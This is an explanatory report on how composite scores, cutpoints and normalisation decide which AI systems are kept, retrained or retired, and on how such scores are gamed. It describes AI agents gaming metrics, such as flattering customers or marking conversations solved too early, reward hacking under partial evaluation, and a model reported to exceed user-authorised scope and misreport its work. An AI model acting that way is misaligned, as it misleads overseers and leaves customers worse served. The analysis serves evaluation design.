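# Composite scores that decide which AI systems are kept, retrained or retired: gaming, cutpoints and selection effects

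## How does a composite score decide what happens to an AI system?

A composite score combines several measurements of the same thing into one number, as school league tables and credit scores do. An organisation that runs many AI systems can use one to decide which systems to keep. It scores each system and compares the score with a cutoff set in advance. It keeps the systems above the cutoff and retrains or retires those below it.

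A composite score can rise even when the systems haven't improved. A developer may have found a way to raise only the score, a system may have had a lucky week, or the operator may have raised the average by removing the worst performers. Someone who looks only at the score cannot tell these cases from real progress.

### Four customer-service agents

A *metric* is one measured quantity, such as the share of customers' problems that a system solves or the cost of a conversation. Metrics in different units, such as dollars and stars, can't be added directly, so *normalisation* converts them to a common range, here 0 to 100. If customers rate conversations from 1 to 5 stars, an average of 3.8 becomes 70, because it is 2.8 of the 4 possible steps above the bottom. If the operator counts a free conversation as 100 and a one-dollar conversation as 0, a cost of 40 cents becomes a "cheapness" of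 60. A *weight* is the number by which the operator multiplies a metric before adding it to the others, and the *composite score* is the sum. A *cutpoint* is a score at which the decision changes.

A company might have four AI agents that answer customers' questions. It scores each agent by giving task success a weight of 0.5, user rating 0.3 and low cost 0.2. It keeps agents that score 70 or more, retires those below 55 and retrains the rest.

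| Agent | Task success (0.5) | User rating (0.3) | Cheapness (0.2) | Composite score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 73 | keep |
| B | 70 | 75 | 55 | 68.5 | retrain |
| C | 60 | 65 | 70 | 63.5 | retrain |
| D | 45 | 60 | 65 | 53.5 | retire |

Agent A's score is 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 73, so it keeps serving customers unchanged. Retraining means any change to the agent itself (further training, new instructions or a different underlying model), after which the company scores it again. A retired agent stops work, and the other agents take over its customers.

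B misses the upper cutpoint by 1.5 points, and D misses the lower one by the same amount. Either could close the gap with 3 more points of task success or 7.5 more points of cheapness, because in a weighted sum any metric can make up for any other. If D cost nothing to run, its cheapness would be 100 and its composite 60.5. The company would then retrain D even though it fails at more than half its tasks and the company had meant to retire such agents. A floor, which is a minimum on one metric that the others cannot make up for, would prevent this.

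### A published formula

Komarla and Szymanski (2026), in *MERCI Cards*, set out a composite of this kind for choosing a language model. Their case is Redo.io, a nonprofit that Komarla founded, whose software helps defence lawyers in California argue that sentencing has been racially unequal. Ordinary code computes the statistics, and a language model drafts the report that explains them. For each candidate model *m* the team computes

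S(m) = w₁Q₁(m) + … + w₉Q₉(m) − w_c·c(m) − w_t·t(m)

and picks the candidate with the highest S. The nine Qs are quality scores on nine dimensions, for example whether the report states the limits of its data. The cost of a report is c, the time it takes to produce is t, and each w is a weight. Before adding anything up, the team rescales every term across the candidates, so that the lowest value among them becomes 0 and the highest 1.

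The team gave a weight of 5 to whether the report compares its statistical methods and reconciles them where they disagree, the dimension that had scored worst in an earlier round. Every other dimension got a weight of 1. The team tried eleven configurations of Opus, Sonnet and GPT models on 18 reports, and had a second language model, the judge, grade each report 15 times. Opus on a high reasoning setting won with 11.94, ahead of Opus with no reasoning at 11.60. Cost and speed affected the score much less than quality did. GPT with reasoning off was the fastest and cheapest candidate, so it lost no points for cost or speed, but it came last with 1.52. Sonnet on its maximum setting was the slowest and most expensive, so it lost the full two points, but it scored 8.48.

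There are two reasons for some caution about these figures. The paper gives 14 as the best possible score, but its weights allow at most 13 (one 5 and eight 1s), and cost and time can only lower the total. The text also says one GPT model judged every candidate, but the results table lists Opus as the judge for the three GPT candidates. If the table is right, part of the gap between the Opus and GPT scores may come from using different judges.

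Komarla and Szymanski did not release the winning model. They decide on release with thresholds instead of the composite. The average judge score, the average human score and every single dimension must each clear a bar. In the round they report, the judge's average was high, at 0.92, but they decided on another round of revision because two dimensions had scored only 0.74 and 0.75 and the three human experts barely agreed with one another (0.08 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would give). They had not set minimums for each dimension in advance, which they report as a failing of their own. On the dimension with the fivefold weight, the judge's score had risen by 0.05 while the humans' score had fallen by 0.02.

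The composite ranked the candidates, and what happened to the winner depended on a stricter test. The customer-service company in the example, by contrast, uses its score alone to make every decision.

### What goes into the number

It helps to write an agent's observed score as a sum of parts:

S = Σ wᵢ(qᵢ + gᵢ) + e

Each metric i has a weight wᵢ. The term qᵢ is the agent's true quality on that metric, meaning how well it does what users and owners want, and gᵢ is the amount gaming adds to the reading. The last term, e, is noise, such as a week of unusually easy customer questions, and is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. The operator sees S and the reading on each metric, but nobody sees q, g and e separately.

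*Improvement* is a rise in S that comes from a rise in q. *Gaming* is a rise that comes from g, with no matching rise in q. It takes no bad intent, and the source can be a developer or the agent itself, if training has taught it a habit that pleases the rater and does nothing for the customer. Suppose that agent B's 68.5 is all true quality to begin with. It can cross the cutpoint of 70 in very different ways:

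| What happened to B | What changed | New score | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers repaired its handling of refunds | q for task success, +4 | 70.5 | +2 |
| B began asking for ratings only after conversations that went well | g for user rating, +6 | 70.3 | 0 |
| The test week had unusually easy questions | e, +2 | 70.5 | 0 |

The company keeps B in all three cases. Gaming can also hide a decline in performance. If B learns to mark conversations as solved before they are, its recorded task success might rise by 10 points while its real success falls by 5. The composite would then rise by 5 points, to 73.5, even though customers are worse off.

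A *selection effect* differs in that the agents stay the same and only the set of scores in view changes. The four agents average 64.6. Once the company retires D, the remaining three average 68.3, so the fleet's mean score rises by almost four points even though every customer of A, B and C gets the same service as last month. Selection can also affect a single agent's record. If the company tests B in five separate weeks and files only the best result, e is still zero on average over the five weeks, but it is probably well above zero in the week on file.

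The equation counts only the aspects of quality that have a metric. An agent that occasionally reads out one customer's address to another could have excellent values of q on all three metrics, and the company would need another source of information to discover the problem.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is best known in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries chose as targets monetary quantities that had moved in step with inflation. The link with inflation then broke down in most cases (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020, *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*).

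Stated like that, Goodhart's law covers several different failures, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort into four categories in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They concede that these categories do not match what Goodhart was discussing. They start with a regulator who cares about a goal G but cannot observe it, and so measures a proxy M and accepts whatever has an M of at least c. The company does much the same with its fleet of agents, using a cutpoint of 70.

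*Regressional* Goodhart requires only an imperfect proxy. If M is G plus random error, then whatever scores high on M probably has both a high G and a favourable error, so its G is predictably lower than its M. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest team is not the best one. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable. It is also the mildest, because anyone who knows roughly how large the errors are can lower high scores to correct for them.

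How mild the effect is depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same model, in which the measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy, and compares different distributions. When the discrepancies follow a bell curve, the law is weak. When they follow a power law, enormous discrepancies are rare but do occur. If their tail is also thicker than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top values of the measure. In the fleet, if scores are off by a few points at most, the company loses little by choosing the top scorer out of a hundred agents. If one of the hundred has found an exploit worth 30 points, that agent will probably rank first whatever its quality.

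In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Among agents that cost between 30 and 60 cents a conversation, the company may have noticed that the cheaper ones give shorter answers and that customers like short answers. An agent with a cheapness of 98 may reply in four words and help nobody, and the earlier data would not have shown this. *Embedded Agency* rates this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply.

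*Causal* Goodhart arises when the regulator acts on the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised for a learned score, illustrates it with the length of answers. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so length goes with quality, but retraining an agent to write at length makes its answers longer without making them better. Manheim and Garrabrant treat this kind of intervention as the defining feature of the variant. A company that instead keeps whichever of its existing agents writes the longest answers may still end up with a fairly informative one. Keeping and retiring agents are acts of selection, while retraining is an intervention, so causal Goodhart arises in the rule's middle band, between 55 and 70, where agents are retrained.

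*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party who has their own goals and knows what the regulator measures. The American bank Wells Fargo measured long-term customer relationships by cross-selling (the number of products per customer) and pressed its staff hard to raise that number. Thomas and Uminsky report that this led to 3.5 million deposit and credit-card accounts that customers had never agreed to. The adversary could also be an AI model. In 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not study this variant because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and warned that its results might stop holding once models could.

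In the score equation, regressional Goodhart comes mostly from e. The causal and adversarial variants contribute to g, accidentally in the causal case and deliberately in the adversarial one. Extremal Goodhart also increases g, though perhaps nobody was trying to cheat and the metric stopped tracking quality at the far end of its range.

### How organisations decide in practice

Some companies sell the single number as a way to make decisions. FutureAGI's *What Is a Performance Impact Score?*, a page by a vendor of evaluation software, gives a worked example for a system that answers questions from documents. The score is 0.4 times groundedness (whether the answer sticks to the documents), plus 0.3 times relevance, 0.2 times the share of outputs in a valid format and 0.1 times a measure of speed. The team compares the new version's score with the old one's and holds the release if the composite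 drops by more than 0.02. A fall of 0.05 in groundedness lowers the composite by 0.02, the most the rule allows, unless a gain on another measure offsets it.

The vendor reasonably argues that without a composite, releases depend on whichever metric the most vocal person watches. With a formula, the team has to define "better" before it ships. Komarla and Szymanski similarly defend their weights on the grounds that later readers can look them up and disagree. But FutureAGI also advises a separate safety test that a system must pass whatever its composite score, and says a score is misdesigned if cost savings can offset a security failure.

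Thomas and Uminsky would go further and avoid combining the metrics into a single score. They argue in part that gaming several metrics at once is harder than gaming one. A weighted sum loses some of that protection, because a developer who needs 1.5 points can get them all from whichever metric is easiest to inflate.

Frontier laboratories, which build the most capable general-purpose models, mostly seem to rely on separate tests, thresholds and judgement. The clearest recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved at the end of September. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did better on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. But it fell short on staying within the scope that users had authorised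 and on telling them accurately what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name.

A composite score could have favoured release. Suppose it gave equal weight to persistence, staying in scope and honest reporting, and the model gained 12 points on the first but lost 4 on each of the others. The average would rise by more than a point, which would favour release under a rule based only on the average. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the situation Jain described, in which progress in one area did not make up for failure in another. The decision still involved judgement. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment,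 there's a trade-off," and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain's remarks don't make clear whether that bar was a figure set in advance or a conclusion reached in a meeting. Nearly two months later, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

Government rules take a similar approach. *Statement 12* of an Australian standard for public agencies requires them to select several complementary metrics, because a single one could create false confidence, and to document the trade-offs between them. It does not prescribe a composite. In the United States, federal agencies must test high-impact AI before they deploy it and monitor it afterwards. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes those duties and finds actual practice "strikingly thin", especially in the private sector. It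 also describes a law school that nearly signed a licence for an AI product whose terms forbade any test or review of it.

There is even less public evidence on fleets where one composite score decides which agents are kept, retrained or retired. FutureAGI's page shows that vendors market such scores, but not how many organisations use them or how the decisions turned out. Komarla and Szymanski cover two rounds of work on one system. Neither source follows a group of agents through repeated rounds of these decisions or checks afterwards whether the high-scoring agents served people better. Better evidence on what happens over many rounds comes from neighbouring fields that have kept records: public leaderboards of AI models, studies of benchmarks, training experiments, and schools and hospitals under numerical targets.

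## Do the stated weights describe what the score rewards?

The company with the four customer-service agents gives task success a weight of 0.5 and user rating a weight of 0.3, but task success may not have the most influence on an agent's rank. A weight sets how many points the composite gains for each point on a metric, and a metric can only separate agents that differ on it. If every agent solved exactly 80% of its customers' problems, the ranking would depend entirely on the other two metrics, even if task success had a weight of 0.9.

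Most of the evidence on whether stated weights describe what a score rewards comes from rankings of countries and universities and from tests of AI models, but the arithmetic is the same for a fleet of AI systems.

### Weight times spread

Multiplying a metric's weight by its standard deviation (the typical distance between an agent's value and the fleet's average) gives a rough measure of the metric's influence. Suppose that after a year the company has a larger fleet whose agents solve problems nearly equally well but still get very different ratings.

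| Metric | Weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation | Share of the composite's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 22% |
| User rating | 0.3 | 12 | 3.6 | 72% |
| Cheapness | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 6% |

The last column squares each product and divides it by the total of the squares, which is correct if the metrics are uncorrelated. An agent that is one standard deviation above average on user rating and one below average on task success scores 1.6 points above the average agent. Although nobody changed the formula, the company now ranks its agents mostly by user rating.

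A fleet whose agents are retired for scoring below a cutpoint may well drift this way by itself. Among the original four agents, task success ranged from 45 to 80 and affected the ranking most. Retiring agent D, which had the lowest task success, cuts the standard deviation of that metric from 12.9 to 8.2. The more a metric determines which agents are retired, the more alike the remaining agents are on it, and differences on other metrics then determine the next round.

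Noise also widens a metric's spread. If only a few customers rate each agent, the average ratings vary by chance, so an unreliable metric can influence the score more than a reliable one with the same weight.

The usual remedy is to standardise each metric by subtracting the fleet's average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that every metric has a spread of 1. Metrics with larger weights then have more influence, but their shares of the variance are proportional to the squares of the weights, so weights of 0.5 and 0.3 produce a ratio of 25 to 9 rather than 5 to 3. Standardising can also inflate small differences. If the agents' costs per conversation differ by fractions of a cent, those fractions will count as much as large differences in another metric.

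### Stated and actual importance in published indices

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, checked six published indices for a gap between stated weights and actual influence. They measure the importance of a metric xᵢ in a composite y as

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

This is the fraction by which the composite's variance would shrink, on average, if every system had the same value of xᵢ. For uncorrelated metrics, it equals the last column of the table above. For correlated metrics, it also includes the contribution of other metrics that vary with xᵢ, so the values can add up to more than 1.

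Their opening example is a dean who rates academics by a plain average of publications, teaching and administrative work. If publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1, publications have an importance of 78% and the other two 1.6% each. The dean can standardise all three, but correlations still distort the result. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 with each other and not at all with publications, each has an importance of 66% and publications only 23%. A researcher could fairly complain that publications count for about a third as much as teaching, even though the formula weights them equally.

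In the real indices, the weights also failed to match each metric's importance. The 2009 Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare countries, gave school enrolment a weight of 11% and income per head 33%, but their importance was 81% and 84%. Literacy and life expectancy had similar importance. Countries that do well on one of the four metrics mostly do well on the others, so each metric alone produces nearly the same ranking. Paruolo and colleagues write that in such cases "the weights are little more than cosmetic".

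In the Times Higher Education Supplement's 2008 university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students, the main measure of teaching, had a stated weight of 20% but only 9% of the total importance. The widest gap was in a sustainability index that gave equal weights to "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world". Holding the first constant would remove roughly two thirds of the index's variance, compared with less than a tenth for the second. The two differ so much because some parts of the index are negatively correlated and partly cancel out.

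The team looked for weights that would give each metric the importance its developer seemed to want. For four of the five indices they tried, no set of positive weights could do so. A negative weight would mean, for example, that a university loses points for teaching better, which nobody would accept, so those developers would have to change the metrics or stop claiming that the weights show importance.

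Paruolo and colleagues also suggest using the importance measure to decide which metric a country or university should work on to raise its score. That advice seems doubtful, because importance measures how the present candidates differ, including differences that come from correlation between metrics. An academic who raises any one metric by a point gains a third of a point in the dean's average. The weights still give a developer with one agent to improve the correct reward per point, but they mislead people who use them to explain why one agent ranks above another.

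### A high value can hide a low one

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights determines how much gain in one metric offsets a loss in the other, and it stays the same however bad one of them gets. With three equally weighted metrics, an agent that scores 95, 95 and 10 averages 66.7, so it beats an agent that scores 65 on all three. If the 10 is the score for protecting customers' data, few owners would agree with that ranking.

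The geometric mean multiplies the values and takes the cube root (the *n*th root for *n* metrics), which reverses the order: the lopsided agent gets about 44.9 and the even one 65. A geometric mean responds to percentage changes, so raising the 10 to 20 lifts the lopsided agent from 44.9 to 56.5, whereas raising one of its 95s to 100 adds less than a point. The United Nations switched the Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010 for this reason. When Paruolo and colleagues recalculated the 2010 index with an ordinary average, the relative importance of its three parts did not change. The switch therefore made it harder to offset a weakness, but the balance of influence among the three parts did not depend on it.

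The geometric mean also has drawbacks. A single zero makes the whole score zero, so the choice of what counts as zero matters a great deal. It also magnifies measurement error in the weakest metric. If an agent scores 95, 95 and 10, but the 10 could really be anything from 5 to 15, the geometric mean ranges from 35.6 to 51.3, while the ordinary average moves by less than two points in either direction. High scores can also still partly compensate for a low one. This agent would beat one that scored 44 on all three metrics, and only a floor would prevent that.

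The category scores behind a single average often differ widely. Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 26.0 overall on an index with four equally weighted categories, but 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. Someone choosing a model for a laboratory would learn little from the overall score.

In *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026) of Cisco tested three OpenAI models on summarizing 114 meetings. Accuracy is the share of a summary's claims that agree with a set of reference notes. Coverage is the share of points in the notes that the summary mentions, and completeness is how much detail it keeps about those points. The plain average in the last column is this report's addition, because the researchers declined to use one as a main basis for decisions in this comparison.

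| Model | Accuracy | Completeness | Coverage | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.583 | 0.814 | 0.804 | 0.734 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.574 | 0.843 | 0.875 | 0.764 |
| gpt-5.1 | 0.553 | 0.886 | 0.942 | 0.794 |

An equally weighted average of accuracy, completeness and coverage would rank gpt-5.1 first, although it is the least accurate of the three models. The models' scores span 0.138 on coverage and 0.030 on accuracy, so coverage has more than four times as much effect on the result. If completeness and coverage split the remaining weight equally, accuracy must have about 72% of the total weight before gpt-5.1 loses first place, and about 85% before the most accurate model wins. A team that gave accuracy half the weight, believing this put accuracy first, would still choose gpt-5.1.

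That might be a good choice, because gpt-5.1's leads on the other two metrics were statistically significant and the differences in accuracy were not. Zhong and colleagues objected to the average because coverage and completeness are not comparable in size. They advise anyone who wants a single number to first define a normalised score or one with weights set by policy. They also suggest setting a minimum for accuracy and choosing on the metrics with large, reliable differences. They did print a plain average in a later comparison of three models on 56 of the meetings, but only as a convenience.

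In Zhong and colleagues' data, high accuracy on some meetings also offsets low accuracy on others within a single metric. The three models' accuracy was between 0.42 and 0.47 on White House press briefings and roughly 0.7 on city-council and company meetings, a difference hidden by the overall figures of 0.55 to 0.58. They suspect that the reference notes for the briefings were too coarse, so that many true statements counted as errors. Someone who saw only the overall figures would have had no reason to check for this.

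Even a simple-looking metric can contain weights that nobody chose. Hospitals often compare warning systems by AUC, which measures how well a system ranks patients by risk across all possible alarm thresholds. But a hospital uses only some of those thresholds because it has limited staff to respond. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, using data on sepsis warnings from eight hospitals. A system with an AUC of 0.806 could serve up to 22.8% more patients who needed care than one with an AUC of 0.826.

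### The other candidates can decide the winner

The customer-service company converts its metrics using fixed ranges, such as 1 to 5 stars. Other teams take the range from the candidates. Komarla and Szymanski, for example, use min-max normalisation, which sets the lowest value in the pool to 0 and the highest to 1.

Suppose the company is choosing between two agents and gives task success and user rating equal weights. Agent X scores 90 on task success and 60 on user rating, while agent Y scores 80 and 75. A third candidate then joins the pool.

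| Pool | X after normalisation | Y after normalisation | Composite of X | Composite of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y only | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With a third agent at (50, 55) | 1 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 1 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| With a third agent at (79, 0) | 1 and 0.80 | 0.09 and 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Only the third agent changes from row to row, while X, Y and the equal stated weights stay the same. The third agent scores 0 in both cases and cannot win, but it determines whether X or Y does. With a third agent at (50, 55), task success has a range of 40 points and user rating a range of 20, so a point of user rating is worth twice as much as a point of task success. With a third agent at (79, 0), the ranges are 11 and 75 points, so a point of task success is worth almost seven times as much as a point of user rating.

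Whoever chooses the candidates can therefore steer the outcome. A developer who wants X to win could submit an old prototype that solves problems adequately but that customers hate. Somebody could also change the outcome by accident, by including a weak baseline for comparison. In Komarla and Szymanski's selection, the winner led the runner-up by 0.34 points. A change of 0.07 in their normalised gap on the dimension with the fivefold weight would have been enough to reverse the order, and adding or dropping one extreme candidate could cause a change that large.

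Normalising costs this way also gives the most expensive candidate the full penalty whether it costs a cent more than the cheapest or ten dollars more. For teams with a fixed budget, Komarla and Szymanski offer the alternative of excluding candidates over a cost or time limit and ranking the rest on quality alone. That version adds up the quality scores without rescaling them, so a third candidate could not change the order of the other two.

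Fixed ranges also avoid the problem, provided the operator sets them before seeing the candidates. They can even be applied to a relative measure. The testing company Artificial Analysis compares models' work on long office projects in pairs and computes Elo ratings, as in chess, so each model's rating depends on its opponents. To include these ratings in its composite, the Intelligence Index, the company freezes each model's rating when it first adds the model and converts it with the formula (Elo − 500)/2000, limited to a fixed range. Models added later therefore cannot change the scores of earlier ones. However, the frozen ratings increasingly differ from those on the company's website, which keep changing.

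Ranking the candidates on each metric and combining the ranks does not help, since ranks also depend on which other candidates are in the pool. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat the tests in a benchmark as voters and the models as candidates. They found that the more the tests disagreed about the ranking, the more sensitive the overall result was to changes that ought to be irrelevant. If X beats Y on every metric, no third candidate and no choice of positive weights can put Y ahead. When the metrics disagree, the order depends on how much a gain on one metric counts against a loss on another, so anything that changes that trade-off can change the order.

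Stability under different weights is therefore not always a strength in a composite. The 2009 Human Development Index barely changes when its weights do because its metrics measure much the same thing. A company that measures both task success and cost does so because good agents are often not the cheap ones, so it should expect its ranking to change with the weights.

### A new version can change what a cutpoint means

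Tests of AI models quickly become outdated, so the organisations that combine them into composite scores keep replacing them. For example, version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, released in January 2026, dropped three widely quoted tests, VentureBeat reported. By late November the index had reached version 5.0.1, with at least four versions in between.

A new version of the tests can push models below a fixed cutpoint. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 60 on version 4.1. In August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1.1, Claude Opus 5 led with 63. On version 4.3, it gave Fable 5 a score of 50 and Opus 5 a score of 51. A company that used only models scoring 55 or more would have approved both in August and rejected both in September, because the tests had become harder.

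The models' scores did not all drop by the same amount, so the company could not correct for the change just by lowering its cutpoint by about 11 points. When GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, the index placed it "beside" its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a passage that the blogger Willison quotes. Version 4.2 followed within days, and on that version Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra four points ahead of Sol. On version 4.3, Astra led Sol by six points, 53 to 47, and tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which had led it on version 4.2.

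The category weights were the same in versions 4.2 and 4.3: 30% for agents, 20% for coding, 30% for general knowledge and 20% for science. Only the tests in two slots changed, and those slots together carried 15% of the weight. One of the new tests was a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, in which a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Astra beat Sol on it by 19.2 percentage points, which at a weight of 10% accounts for 1.9 of the six points between them on the index. The office-projects test has a larger weight, 15%, but Astra's lead of about 85 Elo points there adds only about 0.6 points under the company's current conversion formula, about a third of what Terminal-Bench adds.

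To make gaming harder, Artificial Analysis raised the share of the index's weight on tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40%, and then to 45%. It also removed GPQA Diamond, a science test that had become too easy for leading models. The company had delayed updates to keep the index stable during a run of major launches, then decided it could not wait any longer.

The index's meaning would also have changed if it had been left alone. Once all the leading models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores on it barely differ, so the test stops affecting their order even though its stated weight stays the same. Their order then depends on the tests where their scores still differ. When an operator freezes its formula, this change happens without an announcement.

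Even a small revision to a score can change the decision about a system near a cutpoint. Version 4.1.1 mainly upgraded the models that grade the answers, and Artificial Analysis said that scores rose slightly and the ranking stayed largely the same. In the customer-service fleet, agents B and D were each 1.5 points short of a cutpoint. Before the company adopts a new version of its score, it would need to run the same unchanged agents on both versions and use the paired results to set new cutpoints. Otherwise it could keep B and mistake the effect of a new grader for a successful retraining.

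## When does gaming pay better than improvement?

Agent B is still 1.5 points short of the cutpoint of 70. Its developers can close the gap with 3 more points of task success (weight 0.5) or 5 more points of user rating (weight 0.3). Suppose raising task success by one point takes 4 units of work, because someone has to find out why refunds fail and fix the process. Raising user rating by one point takes only 1 unit if the developers train B to flatter customers. Closing the gap then takes 12 units of work through improvement but only 5 through gaming.

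These figures are invented. The support for this section comes mostly from mathematical models of incentives. Some comes from machine-learning contests and one training experiment on a family of language models, but none comes from a fleet like the company's.

### The price of a point

If a metric has weight w and its next point takes c units of work, one unit of work adds w/c points to the composite score. Repairing refunds adds 0.5/4 = 0.125 points per unit of work, and flattery adds 0.3/1 = 0.3. Developers who care only about the score work on whichever metric has the highest w/c, so they choose flattery until the next point of user rating takes more than 2.4 units of work.

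The company sets w, and could make repairs a better choice than flattery at the current c by giving task success more than four times the weight of user rating, for example 0.66 and 0.14, with cheapness still at 0.2. But it would then largely ignore customers' opinions, including those of customers B never flattered. The company could instead change c by checking conversations for flattery or by giving developers better records of why refunds fail.

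Easy gains run out, so c usually rises. Suppose flattery starts at 1 unit of work per point, and this rate rises by 0.5 with each point gained. After 2.8 points the rate reaches 2.4 units, and from there repairs raise the composite score with less work. B can then reach 70 with the least work by gaining 2.8 points of user rating from flattery and 1.32 points of task success from repairs, which takes about 10 units. Flattery alone would take 11.25 units and repairs alone 12. Slightly more than half of B's rise then comes from gaming and the rest from improvement.

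### Work that no metric covers

B's developers also do work that affects none of the three metrics, such as making sure B never reads out one customer's address to another. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this situation in 1991. Their result, as summarised in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026), is that people shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure.

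A small version with two tasks shows why. Let a be the developers' effort on measured work and b their effort on unmeasured work. They care about doing both well, which is worth m to them per unit of effort, and the company adds a reward β for each unit of measured work. Their payoff is

(m + β)a + mb − ½(a² + b² + ab)

The term in brackets is the cost of effort. It includes ab because the two tasks compete for attention, so work on one makes the other more tiring. The developers raise each kind of effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in, which gives a + ½b = m + β and b + ½a = m. With m = 6, the results are:

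| Reward β | Measured work a | Unmeasured work b | Value to the company if both count equally | Value if unmeasured work counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Every extra unit of reward adds 4/3 of a unit of measured work and removes 2/3 of a unit of unmeasured work. Ignoring the cost of the reward, a stronger reward therefore helps the company if a unit of unmeasured work is worth less than two units of measured work, and hurts it if it is worth more. The score rises in both cases. If the tasks did not compete for attention, the ab term would disappear and the reward would not affect unmeasured work.

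### Is gaming inevitable?

Wang and Huang apply this reasoning to AI agents themselves. They start from five axioms: quality has several dimensions, an evaluation captures fewer dimensions than there are, the agent responds to the evaluation, its resources are limited, and extra tools create new ways for tools to interact badly. They then assume that the agent acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the quality dimensions, with these weights:

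- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that it does not cover

Here wᵢ is the value of dimension i to the owner, and rᵢ is its weight in the evaluation. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the owner's goals, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among the dimensions, with diminishing returns on each.

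The main proposition is that the agent puts less effort into every unmeasured dimension than the owner would want, and that total quality falls below what the same budget could have achieved. The proof takes the ratio of the agent's weight to the owner's on each dimension, which is lowest, at 1 − λ, for the unmeasured ones. Since the budget is fixed, the extra effort on measured dimensions is taken first from the unmeasured ones.

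Suppose the owner gives user rating, task success and data protection a weight of 1 each. The evaluation gives user rating a weight of 3 and task success 1.2, and it does not cover data protection. If λ is 0.5, the agent's weights are the averages of the owner's and the evaluation's, which are 2, 1.1 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, effort is proportional to the squares of the weights. Out of 100 hours, the agent then spends about 73 on user rating, 22 on task success and 5 on data protection, while the owner would want about 33 on each.

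The example also contradicts Wang and Huang's corollary that the agent over-invests in a measured dimension whenever its weight in the evaluation exceeds its true weight. Task success meets that condition (1.2 against 1) but gets 22 hours instead of 33, because user rating attracts so much more of the agent's effort. They propose calculating the ratio of the agent's weight to the owner's before deployment, to predict where an agent will cut corners. The operator of a composite score could do this fairly easily because it knows its own weights, but it should compare the ratios with one another rather than with 1.

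The main proposition follows from its assumptions. The axioms are hard to dispute, as Wang and Huang intended, but the formula for the agent's weights goes beyond them, and most of the result depends on it. A language model might not split a fixed budget between accuracy and data protection. Once it has learned to check a customer's identity, doing so may take almost no extra effort. Wang and Huang suggest a way to test whether an agent's behaviour fits the formula, but they report no experiments.

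The formula also implies that an agent nobody evaluates does exactly what the owner wants, because every rᵢ is then zero and the agent's weights are proportional to the owner's. Evaluation can't make the agent work harder either, because its budget is fixed. A company therefore can't use the proposition to decide whether it would be better off without a score, but it can use the two-task version to work out when a stronger reward is worth having.

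Wang and Huang also consider agents with many tools. They assume that a constant share of tool pairs interact in ways that matter, so the number of quality dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair matters and the company runs five checks per tool, it covers 50 of 55 dimensions with ten tools but only 500 of 5,050 with a hundred. They prove that the share covered shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation also grows with the square of the number of tools. They also claim that distortion must eventually exceed any given level, but their proofs do not establish this. All dimensions count equally in this measure of coverage, and if the 4,550 unmeasured ones together carry 1% of the value, the owner loses little.

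They also argue that a single overall score for a whole task would not help, because it gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. That doesn't follow, because a composite score that included every dimension at its true value would lead the agent to split its effort exactly as the owner wants. Problems arise when the score leaves out dimensions or weights them wrongly.

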